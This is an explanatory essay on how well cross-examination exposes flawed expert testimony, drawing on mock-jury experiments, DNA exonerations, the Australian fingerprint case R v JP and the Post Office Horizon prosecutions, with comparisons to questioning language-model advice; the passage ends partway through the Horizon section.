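# What cross-examination of expert witnesses teaches about questioning AI outputs

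## What is cross-examination of an expert meant to do?

Cross-examination is the questioning of a witness by the opposing side in a trial, usually with leading questions, to test or weaken the testimony. A leading question contains its own answer, as in "You never visited the site, did you?" Courts in common-law countries, which include England, the United States, Canada and Australia, use cross-examination on witnesses of every kind. Experts, who may give opinions in court because of their special training or experience, are harder to cross-examine. The lawyer usually knows less about the subject than the expert does, and the jurors who must decide whom to believe may know even less.

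People who take advice from AI models are in much the same position. They can ask as many follow-up questions as they like, but often cannot tell from the answers whether the advice is sound. Courts have long used cross-examination to deal with this problem, and psychologists have spent about three decades testing how well it works.

### How expert evidence reaches a jury

In a common-law trial, the two sides find and present the evidence, and the judge mostly referees. The English judge Patrick Devlin defended this arrangement by arguing that "two prejudiced searchers starting from opposite ends of the field" will probably miss less than one impartial searcher who starts in the middle. The historian John Langbein has objected that the system leaves evidence-gathering to partisans, whose interests can conflict with finding the truth. *Forensic Science Evidence and the Limits of Cross-Examination*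 (Edmond, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2019) quotes both men. Expert evidence sharpens their disagreement because each side normally picks and pays its own expert.

Preparation for cross-examination begins well before the trial. In American federal civil cases, an expert hired to testify must first write a report. Under the rule, as quoted in a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, the report must contain "a complete statement of all opinions the witness will express" and the reasons for them. It must also give the facts or data the expert considered, the exhibits, the expert's qualifications, recent cases in which the expert testified, and the fee. In the Texas case, one side complained that an expert's report named none of the witnesses or documents its statement of facts relied on.

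Handing over this material before the questioning starts is called disclosure. Without it, the opposing lawyer would first hear the opinion in the courtroom and have no chance to look for its weak points. A party that fails to disclose without a good excuse may lose the right to use the evidence. In American civil cases, lawyers can also question the expert under oath before the trial, which is called a deposition, and later hold the expert to those answers.

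Next, the judge decides whether the jury may hear the expert. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, in the edition printed for the U.S. House of Representatives, the judge decides whether a witness is qualified. Later rules require judges to screen the opinion itself more strictly.

At trial, the lawyer for the side that called the expert first asks about the expert's training, work and conclusions, generally without leading questions. The opposing lawyer then cross-examines, and the first lawyer may ask a few more questions to address weaknesses the cross-examination exposed. The opposing side can later call its own expert, who disputes the first expert's opinion or method and also faces cross-examination. The judge then instructs the jury on the law, including which side has the burden of proof, and the jury decides. Where there is no jury, the judge decides and usually gives reasons.

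Juries usually give no reasons, so trial records seldom show how the questioning affected jurors' beliefs. Much of the research therefore uses mock jurors, research participants who judge a simulated trial.

Edmond and colleagues, writing mainly about Australia, report that most criminal defendants have neither an expert witness of their own nor expert advice when preparing a defence. Cross-examination may then be the only test the prosecution's expert faces.

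### The usual lines of attack

Suppose a warehouse burns down and its owner sues the company that made an electric heater. The owner's expert, a fire investigator, has told the jury that the heater started the fire. The company's lawyer has five usual ways to attack that testimony.

The simplest approach is to challenge the investigator's qualifications by asking, "You have never designed, repaired or tested an electric heater, have you?" The lawyer then asks about payment and bias: "This law firm has hired you eleven times, and you blamed the appliance every time, didn't you?" Neither question tests whether the heater caused the fire, and a witness with thin credentials and a large fee may still be right. The questions give the jury a reason to be careful about the testimony.

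An honest expert can also be biased, without noticing, by what they learn about a case. Edmond and colleagues discuss fingerprint examiners who routinely learn information they do not need to compare two prints, such as a suspect's criminal history. In the warehouse case, the lawyer might ask whether the owner had mentioned the heater before the investigator looked at anything.

Questions about the facts the expert relied on get closer to the opinion itself: "The owner had cleared away the debris before you arrived, so you worked from photographs, didn't you?" A lawyer who has read the report carefully can ask this without knowing much about fires. The same lawyer can also ask about an earlier inconsistent statement, if someone has gone through the expert's old reports and transcripts: "In 2019 you wrote that burn marks alone cannot show where a fire began, didn't you?"

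The most searching line of questioning concerns the method and its error rate: "You cannot tell this jury how often investigators who use your method name the wrong cause, can you?" It is also the hardest to use, because the lawyer has to know what a proper test of the method would look like and the jury has to see why the lack of one matters. Courts went a long time without asking this about fingerprints. Edmond and colleagues note that the first independent studies of whether examiners' procedures work came after 2009, about a century after Australian courts began to accept fingerprint evidence.

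### Why the law relies on it

John Henry Wigmore (1863–1943), an American scholar of evidence law, called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", a phrase lawyers have repeated ever since. He ranked cross-examination above trial by jury as the lasting contribution of Anglo-American law to trial procedure. Wigmore was judging from experience, and he died decades before psychologists began to test his claim on expert testimony.

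The US Supreme Court put the same confidence into practice in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a civil case about whether a drug had caused birth defects. Since the 1920s, as the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, many American judges had admitted scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. *Daubert* made the judge a gatekeeper who must ask whether the science is reliable and relevant. The Court suggested factors to consider, including whether anyone could prove the theory false, whether other scientists had reviewed the work, and how often the technique goes wrong. Later decisions extended the gatekeeping duty to all expert testimony.

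The justices also considered what would happen if weak science got past the judge. They said the opposing side could question the expert hard and present its own evidence, and the judge could carefully explain to the jurors which side had to prove its case. They called these the "traditional and appropriate means of attacking shaky but admissible evidence". A judge who doubts an expert can therefore let the testimony in and leave the rest to the lawyers and the jury.

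Edmond and colleagues find it awkward that one opinion requires reliability and also allows shaky evidence. The Law Commission for England and Wales, which advises on law reform, was also uneasy. In its 2011 review of expert evidence in criminal cases, it doubted that cross-examination, contrary experts and the judge's guidance gave enough protection against such evidence. The chance to cross-examine is one of the main justifications for admitting questionable expert evidence, so if cross-examination does not work, the case for lenient admission is much weaker.

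### What would count as working

Anyone who wants accurate decisions shouldn't judge a cross-examination by how much it lowers the jury's belief in the expert, because the expert may have been right. The opposing lawyer may be satisfied just to have lowered that belief.

Suppose researchers prepare two versions of the same testimony, one sound and one with a serious flaw in the method. Mock jurors rate how much they believe each version, from 0 to 10. Before any questioning, they give the sound version a 7 and the flawed version a 6, so they have barely noticed the flaw. Cross-examination could then change the ratings in quite different ways.

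| | Sound testimony | Flawed testimony | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before questioning | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| After questioning: general scepticism | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| After questioning: sensitivity | 7 | 3 | 4 |

General scepticism means believing both sound and flawed testimony less. Both ratings have dropped by two points, and the jurors are no better at telling good evidence from bad. Sensitivity means believing sound testimony more than flawed testimony. In the last row, the gap between the ratings has grown from one point to four, and the sound expert's rating hasn't fallen. A safeguard works if it widens this gap.

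The difference matters when someone has to act on the testimony. Suppose a juror relies on any expert rated above 5, and so relies on both versions before the questioning. If the ratings after questioning are 5 and 4, the juror rejects both, including the sound testimony. Only ratings like 7 and 3 lead the juror to use the sound testimony and reject the flawed.

An experiment that uses only flawed testimony therefore cannot settle whether cross-examination works. If belief fell from 6 to 4, the questions might seem to have exposed the flaw, even if they would have lowered belief in a sound expert just as much. A proper test needs both sound and flawed testimony, each with and without cross-examination, to measure how much the questioning changes the gap in belief between them. That change is (7 − 3) − (7 − 6) = 3 in the sensitivity row and (5 − 4) − (7 − 6) = 0 under general scepticism.

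General scepticism is sometimes useful. If most experts in a field were unreliable, jurors who believed all of them less would make fewer mistakes. But a judge could probably get the same result with a plain warning, without a skilled lawyer spending a day questioning the witness.

### When the adviser is a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can give advice and answer follow-up questions. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing to predict how passages of text continue, then train it further to give answers that people find useful. People who doubt its advice tend to question it as a curious client would question a consultant. They ask for reasons or sources, ask whether it is sure, or raise an objection. Some ask the same thing again in a new conversation, which is roughly like looking for a witness's earlier inconsistent statement.

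Questioning an AI is like questioning an expert witness in the ways that matter most. The person asking often knows less about the subject than the answers seem to contain, and the answers are fluent and hard to check. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the US federal courts' evidence rules, also compares worries about the reliability of AI output to those about expert witnesses. Its examples include bias in the underlying data and the use of a system for purposes nobody intended.

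The same committee also states flatly that an AI process cannot be cross-examined. It gives as examples a program that compares two works of art and a facial recognition system run by someone who merely "pressed the button". Those programs stop after giving a result, whereas a language model will keep answering questions. The open issue is whether its later answers reveal anything about the first one.

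The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no American evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (abstract in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). The defence lawyer could cross-examine the officer, but the officer might have no idea how the model reached its answer.

The committee has drafted a warning that judges could give jurors about machine-generated evidence, and a small change in its wording shows how easily sensitivity and general scepticism get mixed up. In the version from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), jurors were not to assume that evidence was reliable "or unreliable" simply because a machine had produced it. The May 2026 draft omits "or unreliable", so it cautions jurors only against believing too much and doesn't help them tell a good output from a bad one.

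An ordinary user also has less to work with than a trial lawyer. The user usually has no report to study beforehand and no opposing expert to consult, and must both ask the questions and judge the answers.

### Two predictions

Wigmore and the *Daubert* court both assumed that questioning exposes weak experts. An expert with good data and a tested method can explain the opinion however the questions are put. An expert who lacks them will sooner or later have to admit a gap, contradict the report or dodge a question, and the jury will notice. If this is right, belief in sound testimony should stay near 7 while belief in flawed testimony drops towards 3.

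The rival prediction is that questioning favors witnesses who perform well, even when they are wrong. Edmond and colleagues say the result of a cross-examination depends on the lawyer's ability and resources, and on whether the people deciding the case understand the answers. It also depends on the witness's resilience and persuasiveness, as well as their knowledge and honesty. Suppose the flawed expert has testified fifty times and the sound one never has. The veteran stays calm and keeps a rating of 6, while the newcomer hesitates, qualifies every answer and falls from 7 to 5. The jurors now believe the worse evidence more, and they would have done better without the cross-examination. How often this happens depends partly on calibration, the match between how confident a source sounds and how often it is right.

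When an expert's testimony is flawed and the expert is also a poor speaker, cross-examination should reduce belief in the testimony whether it exposes the flaws or only the poor delivery. Watching the trial won't show which of these happened. Telling them apart requires a witness who is mistaken but stays fluent however long the questioning lasts. Human experts need talent or practice to do that, but a language model can do it on almost any subject.

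## Does cross-examination help jurors spot flawed science?

Cross-examination can expose a flawed study only if a lawyer notices the flaw and asks about it, and the jurors understand the answer and give it weight. Psychologists have tested these steps separately, mostly by varying the quality of the science behind the expert's opinion.

### Which flaws jurors notice on their own

Several of these experiments use a sexual harassment case in which a psychologist testifies about her own study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women at work. Such a study can go wrong in three common ways. It may lack a control group, so nobody knows how the men would have behaved without seeing the material. It may have a confound, which is a second difference between the groups that could explain the result, for example if the men who saw the material also worked for a harsher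 boss. Or it may suffer from experimenter bias, which can arise when the people rating the men's behaviour know who saw the material and what the psychologist expects to find. The usual remedy is blinding, which keeps that knowledge from the raters.

Without help, jurors mostly notice only a missing control group. In *Expert Evidence*, an overview of her laboratory's work, Kovera reports that mock jurors in a 2009 study by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez missed confounds and experimenter bias. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) tested the same flaws in a case with a child victim. Participants rated the study without a control group lower than the sound study, but did not rate the studies with a confound or experimenter bias significantly lower. When the control group was missing, hearing that the study had been published made participants more inclined to think the defendant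 guilty.

Jurors can overlook even a missing control group, which Kovera's article for the Association for Psychological Science lists among the flaws they failed to recognise. This may be partly because jurors differ in their need for cognition, the degree to which people enjoy thinking hard. *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* (Austin, 2013) describes a 2008 experiment in which McAuliff and Kovera measured this trait. Jurors who scored high sided with the expert more often when the study had a control group, while those who scored low treated the two versions alike.

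People also criticise a study less when they encounter it in a trial than when they read about it elsewhere. Jacqueline Austin Chorn and Kovera make this point in a 2019 paper, which Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* quotes. Jurors may assume that evidence is sound because a judge admitted it.

### What judges and lawyers notice

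That assumption overestimates judges. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave Florida judges one sound and three flawed versions of the harassment study. The judges admitted all four versions at the same rate and very rarely mentioned the flaw when explaining their decisions, according to Palo Alto University's extracts. In a national survey, 91% of state trial judges thought they should screen scientific evidence, but only 52% thought their education had prepared them to do it.

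Lawyers given the same materials did no better. In a 2002 study by Kovera, Russano and McAuliff, 95% of attorneys said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whatever the quality of the research. Most said they routinely did this with experts who hurt their case. They seldom planned to ask about the design of the expert's research, and they challenged it as often when it was sound as when it was flawed.

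Austin looked more closely at the questions lawyers would write. She recruited 95 attorneys, largely through acquaintances, and gave them a short summary of a lawsuit based on a real case, *Hoffman v. Board of Education*. A psychologist had tested a boy in kindergarten, scored his IQ at 74 and recommended remedial classes, which state law allowed for scores below 75. Years later, he scored in the average range on a new IQ test. He sued the school board, which planned to call the psychologist as an expert.

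About a third of the attorneys read that the psychologist had used a dependable test without knowing what score to expect. Another third read that she had expected the boy to be intellectually disabled before she tested him. The rest read that the test had low reliability, meaning that its scores were less consistent when someone repeated it or a different examiner gave it.

Each attorney wrote five questions. Of the 29 who had read about the psychologist's expectations, 10 asked about them, compared with 4 of the other 61. Attorneys who had read about this flaw were more likely to ask about it, but about two-thirds of them didn't.

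When reliability was low, the attorneys could tell that something was wrong, but they didn't ask more questions about reliability, and many misread the figures. They rated the unreliable test at 3.6 on a seven-point scale, against about 4.1 for the sound one. About 70% would have tried to exclude it, compared with 47% of the attorneys who read about a reliable test, although the planned comparison of all three groups fell short of statistical significance. One attorney wrote, "This test had nearly a 30 percent error rate, correct?" But the reliability scores, which ran from 0.64 to 0.73, measure how closely sets of scores agree on a scale from 0 to 1, not the share of children the test gets wrong. A competent expert could correct the lawyer in a sentence, and the jury would probably conclude that the test was fine.

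Only 16 of the 88 attorneys who described their education had any real scientific training. As a group, they still rated cross-examination 5.3 out of 7 as a way to teach jurors about flaws in the science.

### When the lawyer asks the right question

Researchers can avoid the lawyers' limits by writing the questions themselves. They compare a naive cross-examination, on topics such as credentials and pay, with a scientifically informed one, in which the lawyer gets the expert to explain the method and its weaknesses.

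The first results were discouraging. In 1994 Kovera and colleagues varied how strongly a lawyer cross-examined an expert in a child sexual abuse case. Stronger cross-examination changed neither the student jurors' verdicts nor their opinion of the evidence. In 1999 Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert used the harassment case and varied the construct validity of the expert's study, meaning whether it measured what it was supposed to measure. Informed questioning didn't help students tell the good study from the poor one. They relied on simpler cues, such as whether the participants were workers or undergraduates. The researchers suspected that their lawyer had explained the scientific principle without showing how the expert's own study violated it.

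Austin and Kovera made that connection in later work, published in 2015. Students heard an expert on eyewitness memory whose research either had a control group or lacked one. After a long, informed cross-examination, they rated the research with a control group as more valid, but after questions about credentials, they rated both versions highly. The first result shows sensitivity, though the cross-examination didn't change their verdicts. Austin adds that the students had partly noticed the missing control group without help, so the questioning seems to have strengthened a doubt they already had.

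Austin then tried the IQ case on New Yorkers who were eligible for jury service, in the second of the two experiments she and Kovera published in 2019. They watched actors in a filmed trial of about 75 minutes, and 192 of them saw the psychologist testify. In the sound version, the psychologist had tested every child in the kindergarten. In the biased version, she had tested only children the school thought might need remedial classes, so she knew what to expect. In a third version, the test's reliability was between 0.70 and 0.76 instead of above 0.90.

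Some jurors heard a lawyer ask about the psychologist's fee, her past mistakes and whether any test can measure intelligence. Others also heard a lawyer or the judge ask her to explain reliability and bias, then apply both concepts to her own test. In the biased version, she admitted that her expectations could have made the result invalid.

The admission didn't help. On average, jurors gave the sound test 4.5 out of 7, the less reliable test 4.6 and the biased test 4.2. Informed questioning didn't widen those gaps or change verdicts. Yet the jurors had paid attention, averaging 87% on a memory test, and four in five correctly recalled whether the psychologist had known what to expect. They seem to have remembered this without seeing it as much of a reason to doubt her.

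This result should be read cautiously. Austin describes the lower reliability scores as acceptable, and the psychologist called them average, so jurors who didn't rate the test lower may have been right. The verdict was also not a sensitive measure. Another 40 people watched the trial without the psychologist, and their verdicts weren't significantly different. If her testimony had little effect on the verdict, better questions about it couldn't have had much effect.

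The experiment was also small for its purpose. With 192 jurors split among nine versions, each group had about 21, and ratings of the test had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. Estimating how much a lawyer's informed questions widen the gap requires comparing four of those groups, so the standard error is about 1.25 × √(4/21), or 0.55 points, and the margin of error is about 1.1 points either way. If informed questioning had widened the gap by most of a point on the seven-point scale, Austin would probably have missed it.

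### When jurors talk it over

Austin's jurors gave their verdicts alone. Jessica Salerno and her colleagues have let mock jurors deliberate, and have given them two experts to compare.

In Salerno and McCauley's 2009 experiment, 55 college students listened to a civil trial with one good and one poor expert. Half heard lawyers cross-examine both experts, and the other half heard no cross-examination. Cross-examination lowered students' opinion of the poor expert but not of the good one, according to the abstract in Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021). Austin points out that the lawyers asked the poor expert about his methods and the good expert only about his credibility. The students' apparent sensitivity to the experts' quality may therefore reflect the more damaging questions put to the poor expert, which might have hurt a good expert just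 as much.

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, ran a larger experiment with 192 students in 32 juries of six. The case involved a worker who blamed his colon cancer on chemicals at his workplace. One side's expert relied on a sound study of rats exposed to the chemicals, while the other's relied on a study that had no control group, dosed the rats unrealistically and hadn't been peer reviewed. The researchers varied which side had the better study, so students couldn't do well just by sympathising with the worker.

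Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. Half the juries also heard a lawyer question the weak expert about the flaws in his study. Students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after deliberating.

| What the lawyers asked about | When students rated the experts | Strong expert | Weak expert | Gap |
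|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and pay | Before deliberation | 4.64 | 4.88 | −0.24 |
| Credentials and pay | After deliberation | 4.76 | 4.36 | 0.40 |
| Credentials, pay and flaws in the study | Before deliberation | 4.52 | 4.45 | 0.07 |
| Credentials, pay and flaws in the study | After deliberation | 5.07 | 3.52 | 1.55 |

Before deliberation, students who had heard questions about the flaws still found the two experts almost equally credible. The gap between their ratings of the experts was only 0.31 points larger than among students who had heard questions about credentials and pay alone. After deliberation, it was 1.15 points larger. The weak expert's rating had dropped by nearly a point and the strong expert's had risen, so the students had not simply become more sceptical of both experts.

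Four-fifths of the students' comments on the experts concerned the research itself. Oddly, juries that spent a larger share of their comments on things like credentials and pay were more likely to reach the verdict that fitted the better science. Salerno and colleagues think that students who already favoured the strong expert used these simpler points to win over people who hadn't followed the science. The result was borderline and rests on only 32 juries, so it needs repeating.

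The experiment leaves two doubts about cross-examination. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that matched the better science. And as in 2009, the strong expert never had to answer questions about his methods, so nobody knows how much they would have hurt his credibility.

### Bite marks, fingerprints and guns

Forensic examiners usually testify that two things match, and a lawyer can ask how they know. Thompson and Scurich (2019), in *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence*, tested such questions on jurors at a county courthouse. There were 225 jurors, according to Knowt's *Study Notes*, a third-party summary of the paper. They read about a case in which a man had bitten a bar owner during an extortion attempt and a forensic dentist testified that the suspect's teeth matched the bite.

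In some transcripts, the defence lawyer got the dentist to admit that the match rested on his own judgment and that his field had no formal rules for declaring one. The researchers also varied whether he had seen a note describing the suspect as a gang member who kept escaping punishment. Jurors found the dentist less credible and convicted less often when he admitted using subjective judgment, and also when he admitted having seen the note.

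Jurors found the dentist most credible when his laboratory had kept the note from him. According to Knowt, they rated his credibility 0.6 to 0.7 points higher on a seven-point scale than in the other versions, and also higher than when nobody mentioned the note.

These jurors cared about blinding, while the jurors in the IQ case hardly did. Jurors can probably imagine how a police note about a gang member could sway a dentist more easily than how a psychologist's expectations could change a child's test score. The lawyers in the bite-mark case also argued about blinding, instead of leaving jurors to work out what the admission meant.

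Blinding removes only one source of error and doesn't show that anyone can reliably match teeth to a bruise. Knowt reports that the odds of a conviction were six times as high with a blinded dentist as when blinding never came up, although the estimate is very imprecise. The jurors were right to prefer a blinded examiner, but they may have trusted the method too much.

A better way to test examiners is to give them samples whose source is already known and count their mistakes. *Juror appraisals of forensic evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) reports two experiments on how jurors respond to the results of these proficiency tests. In the first, with 1,398 people, jurors convicted less often when the examiner had a poor record than when nobody mentioned the record. A good record did not increase convictions. In the second, with 1,420 people, cross-examination reduced both guilty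 votes and ratings of the examiner when the examiner had a poor record. Jurors need no training to understand that someone often gets the answer wrong, but a lawyer can raise a poor record only if someone has tested the examiner and disclosed the score.

Cross-examination seemed less effective against firearms examiners. *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony* (Garrett, Scurich and Crozier, 2020) reports another pair of large experiments, in which participants read about an examiner who compared cartridge casings. Guilty verdicts were three times as common when the examiner declared a match as when the result was inconclusive. The second experiment added cross-examination for some of its 1,260 participants, with no apparent effect on their verdicts. With that many people, a small sample probably doesn't explain the lack of effect. CSAFE, a forensic statistics research centre,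 notes in its 2020 summary of the paper that nobody has adequately tested the methods firearms examiners use, so jurors can't judge how good an examiner is. Without such tests, the lawyer also has no solid error rate to ask about.

### Why the results conflict

Lawyers can easily make jurors think less of an expert. In a 1990 experiment that Austin describes, Kassin, Williams and Saunders had a lawyer begin cross-examining a psychologist with a question that attacked the psychologist's credibility. Students rated the psychologist lower whether the answer was yes or no, and even if the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same tactic didn't lower their ratings of the alleged victim. Students may have felt able to judge her story for themselves, but not the psychologist's testimony.

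Attacks on pay follow a similar pattern. Cooper and Neuhaus found in 2000 that mock jurors distrusted highly paid experts who testified often, but only when the testimony was too technical to follow.

Krauss and Sales (2001) studied an expert who predicted that a defendant would be dangerous in future. Questions about method, specifically the reliability of such predictions, lowered jurors' belief in the expert more than questions about general credibility did. But the researchers didn't vary the quality of the evidence, so they couldn't say whether jurors had become better judges of it.

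In the experiments where jurors got better at telling good evidence from bad, they could usually see for themselves why the flaw mattered. They could understand an examiner who failed a test, or a rat study with no control group. With reliability scores and construct validity, jurors have to learn an idea and then work out how much it should count. A lawyer's explanation may not be enough. Cross-examination didn't help jurors in the 1999 experiment, where the lawyer didn't connect the principle to the expert's study. It helped in Austin and Kovera's later work, where the lawyer made that connection, but not in the IQ case, even though the psychologist applied the principle to her own test.

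Comparison may also help, since choosing the better of two studies is probably easier than judging one alone. Salerno's students chose between two studies of the same chemicals, while jurors in the IQ case heard about a single test and had to decide how good it was.

These explanations are tentative because the experiments differ in several ways at once. For instance, the 2015 work on control groups used students, while the IQ trial used a much more varied group of adults.

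These experiments also don't settle whether jurors can tell an unfair attack on a good study from a fair one, which is at least as important as whether they can recognise a missing control group. When Austin's psychologist had used a sound test, the informed questions gave her a chance to say so, and Salerno's strong experts weren't asked about their research at all. But of the 29 attorneys who read about the sound IQ test, 7 still planned to challenge its validity in general terms. A lawyer can make a good study sound shaky by asking about its sample size, its funding and everything it didn't measure.

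### Are mock trials a fair test?

Critics of mock-jury research say that participants often don't deliberate, that their verdicts have no real consequences, and that the lawyers are played by actors or appear only in writing.

Austin replies that letting jurors deliberate would probably change little, citing research suggesting that juries rarely discuss expert testimony and tend to end up close to where they began. But in Salerno's juries, about 41% of comments concerned the experts, and jurors' opinions of the experts changed a good deal. Their trial was almost entirely a contest between two scientists, so juries in ordinary cases may spend less time on the experts. Still, the critics are right that an experiment without deliberation can miss an effect that appears once people start arguing.

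The lack of consequences for mock jurors is harder to fix. *Juror Characteristics and Decision Making in a Developed Coercive Control Case* (2025) describes the argument that even the most realistic simulation lacks the "burden of justice" that real jurors feel. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (2026), a vignette study, found that research quality didn't affect participants' judgments of guilt. The paper warns against concluding that quality doesn't matter in court, partly because participants faced no consequences and heard no opposing arguments.

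The jurors in the IQ case already remembered the testimony well. Real stakes would probably have made them try harder, but trying harder wouldn't have taught them how much an examiner's expectations can distort a score.

The scripted questions in these experiments are better than most of those Austin's attorneys wrote. But those attorneys, who had practiced for six or seven years on average, were paid $30 and worked from a short summary. A specialist preparing for a major trial has months, the expert's full report and often a scientific adviser. The specialist can also remind jurors of an important admission during closing argument and explain why it matters.

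Experiments can also exaggerate the effect of cross-examination when the questioning is unrealistic. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making* (2024), a systematic review, discusses an experiment in which cross-examination reversed the effect of an expert's testimony. Critics objected that the questioning went further than a real court would allow.

Mock trials let researchers measure the effect of cross-examination, because they write the testimony, know which study is flawed, and can show the same trial to other people with the questioning left out. Real trials have real stakes, jury deliberation and sometimes highly skilled lawyers, but there is often no independent way to know which expert was right, and nobody can rerun the trial without the cross-examination.

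## When have real trials exposed unreliable experts?

DNA testing sometimes clears a prisoner years after the trial. Researchers can then read the transcript to see what the prosecution's experts told the jury and what the defence lawyer asked them.

### Convictions that DNA overturned

For *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, looked for the trial transcripts of 156 Americans who were convicted after forensic testimony and later cleared by DNA testing. They found 137. In 82 of those trials, or 60%, an analyst called by the prosecution gave invalid testimony, meaning conclusions that misstated the scientific data or had no data behind them. The 82 trials involved 72 analysts from 52 laboratories, practices and hospitals in 25 states.

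Many of the analysts had compared blood types, as in the 1979 rape trial of Gary Dotson in Illinois. An analyst told the jury that a stain contained type B substances and that 11% of men, including Dotson, could have left it. But the woman who had accused Dotson was also type B. The substances could have come from her, so the test could not rule out any man. A lawyer could have shown the jury that the 11% figure was worthless by asking the analyst for the woman's blood type and then asking what it meant for that figure.

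Garrett and Neufeld found that the defence seldom cross-examined analysts about the invalid part of their testimony and seldom had its own expert. When the defence did challenge the testimony, judges seldom did anything about it.

These findings don't show how often cross-examination fails, because Garrett and Neufeld could study only trials that had gone wrong. Suppose prosecutors use flawed forensic evidence against 100 innocent people, and cross-examination exposes the flaw in 90 of the trials. Juries acquit those 90 people, so they never need DNA evidence to clear them. Researchers who study exonerations see only the other 10 trials, where cross-examination failed every time, even though it failed in only 10% of all the trials.

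The transcripts are more useful for learning what went wrong in the trials that ended badly. In most of those trials, the lawyer never raised the flaw, so the jurors could not respond to it. That fits the experiments in which attorneys overlooked flaws in an expert's research.

### A fingerprint examiner under informed questioning

In the Australian case *R v JP*, the defence lawyer did ask. In October 2014, the elderly occupants of a house in Dubbo, New South Wales, woke to find someone who looked like a teenager searching their bedroom. Police lifted a partial print from a jewellery box. A detective sergeant, the senior fingerprint examiner in the region, matched it to the left thumb of a boy called JP in the records. The prosecutor accepted that there was effectively no other evidence against him. A children's court magistrate heard the case without a jury in January 2015.

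Edmond and colleagues describe it as the first sustained challenge to fingerprint evidence in an Australian criminal case. The lawyer cross-examined the examiner over three days, drawing partly on a guide that Edmond and other researchers had published the year before.

The examiner used a procedure called ACE-V, in which one examiner analyses the print from the scene, compares it with the suspect's print and evaluates whether they match. Another examiner then verifies the result. The procedure doesn't specify how similar two prints must be to count as a match, so each examiner has to decide.

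The lawyer asked the expert whether he could have made a mistake. The expert said he had not, and that the method was infallible if he used it correctly. The lawyer then read him part of a 2009 review by the US National Research Council, which called claims of a zero error rate "unrealistic". The expert had never heard of the review, and he disagreed with it.

In 2016 a council of scientists advising President Obama concluded that trained fingerprint examiners have real expertise and that their errors tend to be missed matches. But it also found that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 cases, based on an FBI study, or 1 in 18, based on a study by another crime laboratory.

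Such error rates matter most when a fingerprint is the only evidence. Suppose police compare a print with those of 100 local people, one of whom left it. Among the other 99, they should expect about 0.3 false matches if 1 comparison in 306 produces one, and five or six if 1 in 18 does. Nobody can make this calculation for JP, because the record doesn't make clear how he became a suspect.

The lawyer also asked what the match meant. The examiner said he was 100% certain that JP was the only possible source of the print. In 2012 a working group at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which included senior fingerprint examiners, had recommended that examiners stop making such claims because neither data nor statistics supported them. When the lawyer read him the recommendation, the examiner replied, "Well it's someone's opinion in America."

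He said that in his own mind he was immune to bias. He knew another examiner's conclusion before he compared the prints, but said he treated it as a hypothesis to confirm or reject. Edmond and colleagues know of no research suggesting that this protects anyone from bias. In experiments by the psychologist Itiel Dror, experienced examiners reversed some of their own earlier decisions after receiving suggestive information about the same prints. Questioning is a poor way to find this kind of error, because a witness can honestly deny an influence they are unaware of.

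The defence lawyer tried to put an extract from the National Research Council's review into evidence. The prosecutor objected that the witness had not recognised the review as authoritative, and the extract was not admitted. Not knowing the research therefore helped the witness, because the lawyer could have used the review against him if he had read and accepted it.

The magistrate found JP guilty. He accepted that fingerprint evidence could be unreliable and that bias could affect it, but he called the examiner's opinion "unshaken", noting that no defence expert had contradicted it and nobody had shown a mistake in this case. He also thought it very unlikely that two people in Dubbo had the same thumbprint. But an examiner can mistake similar prints for a match, so the court needed to know how often that happens. A Supreme Court judge dismissed JP's appeal, noting that the magistrate had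 the advantage of watching the examiner answer.

The magistrate looked for a mistake in this particular match, and so set a standard that cross-examination could hardly meet. An examiner who makes an honest mistake doesn't know about it, so he can't reveal it under questioning.

The lawyer used Edmond's guide, so Edmond and colleagues have a stake in the case. They chose this case because such challenges are rare. A jury might have reacted differently. The print may in fact have been JP's, in which case the court reached the right verdict but treated the evidence as stronger than it was.

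### The Post Office's accounting software

Defendants in the Post Office prosecutions in England and Wales also had to point to a specific error, this time in a computer system called Horizon. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999. The system calculated how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran it. The Post Office used its own lawyers to prosecute many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon, some of them brought by other authorities.

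Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which later doubted that cross-examination was a sufficient test of expert evidence, recommended that Parliament drop this requirement. The requirement burdened prosecutors, and the Commission thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it hadn't. If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the computer was reliable.

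That evidence was almost impossible for sub-postmasters to get. They could see that the figures were wrong, but not why. Fujitsu kept the records of known faults, and the Post Office decided what to disclose.

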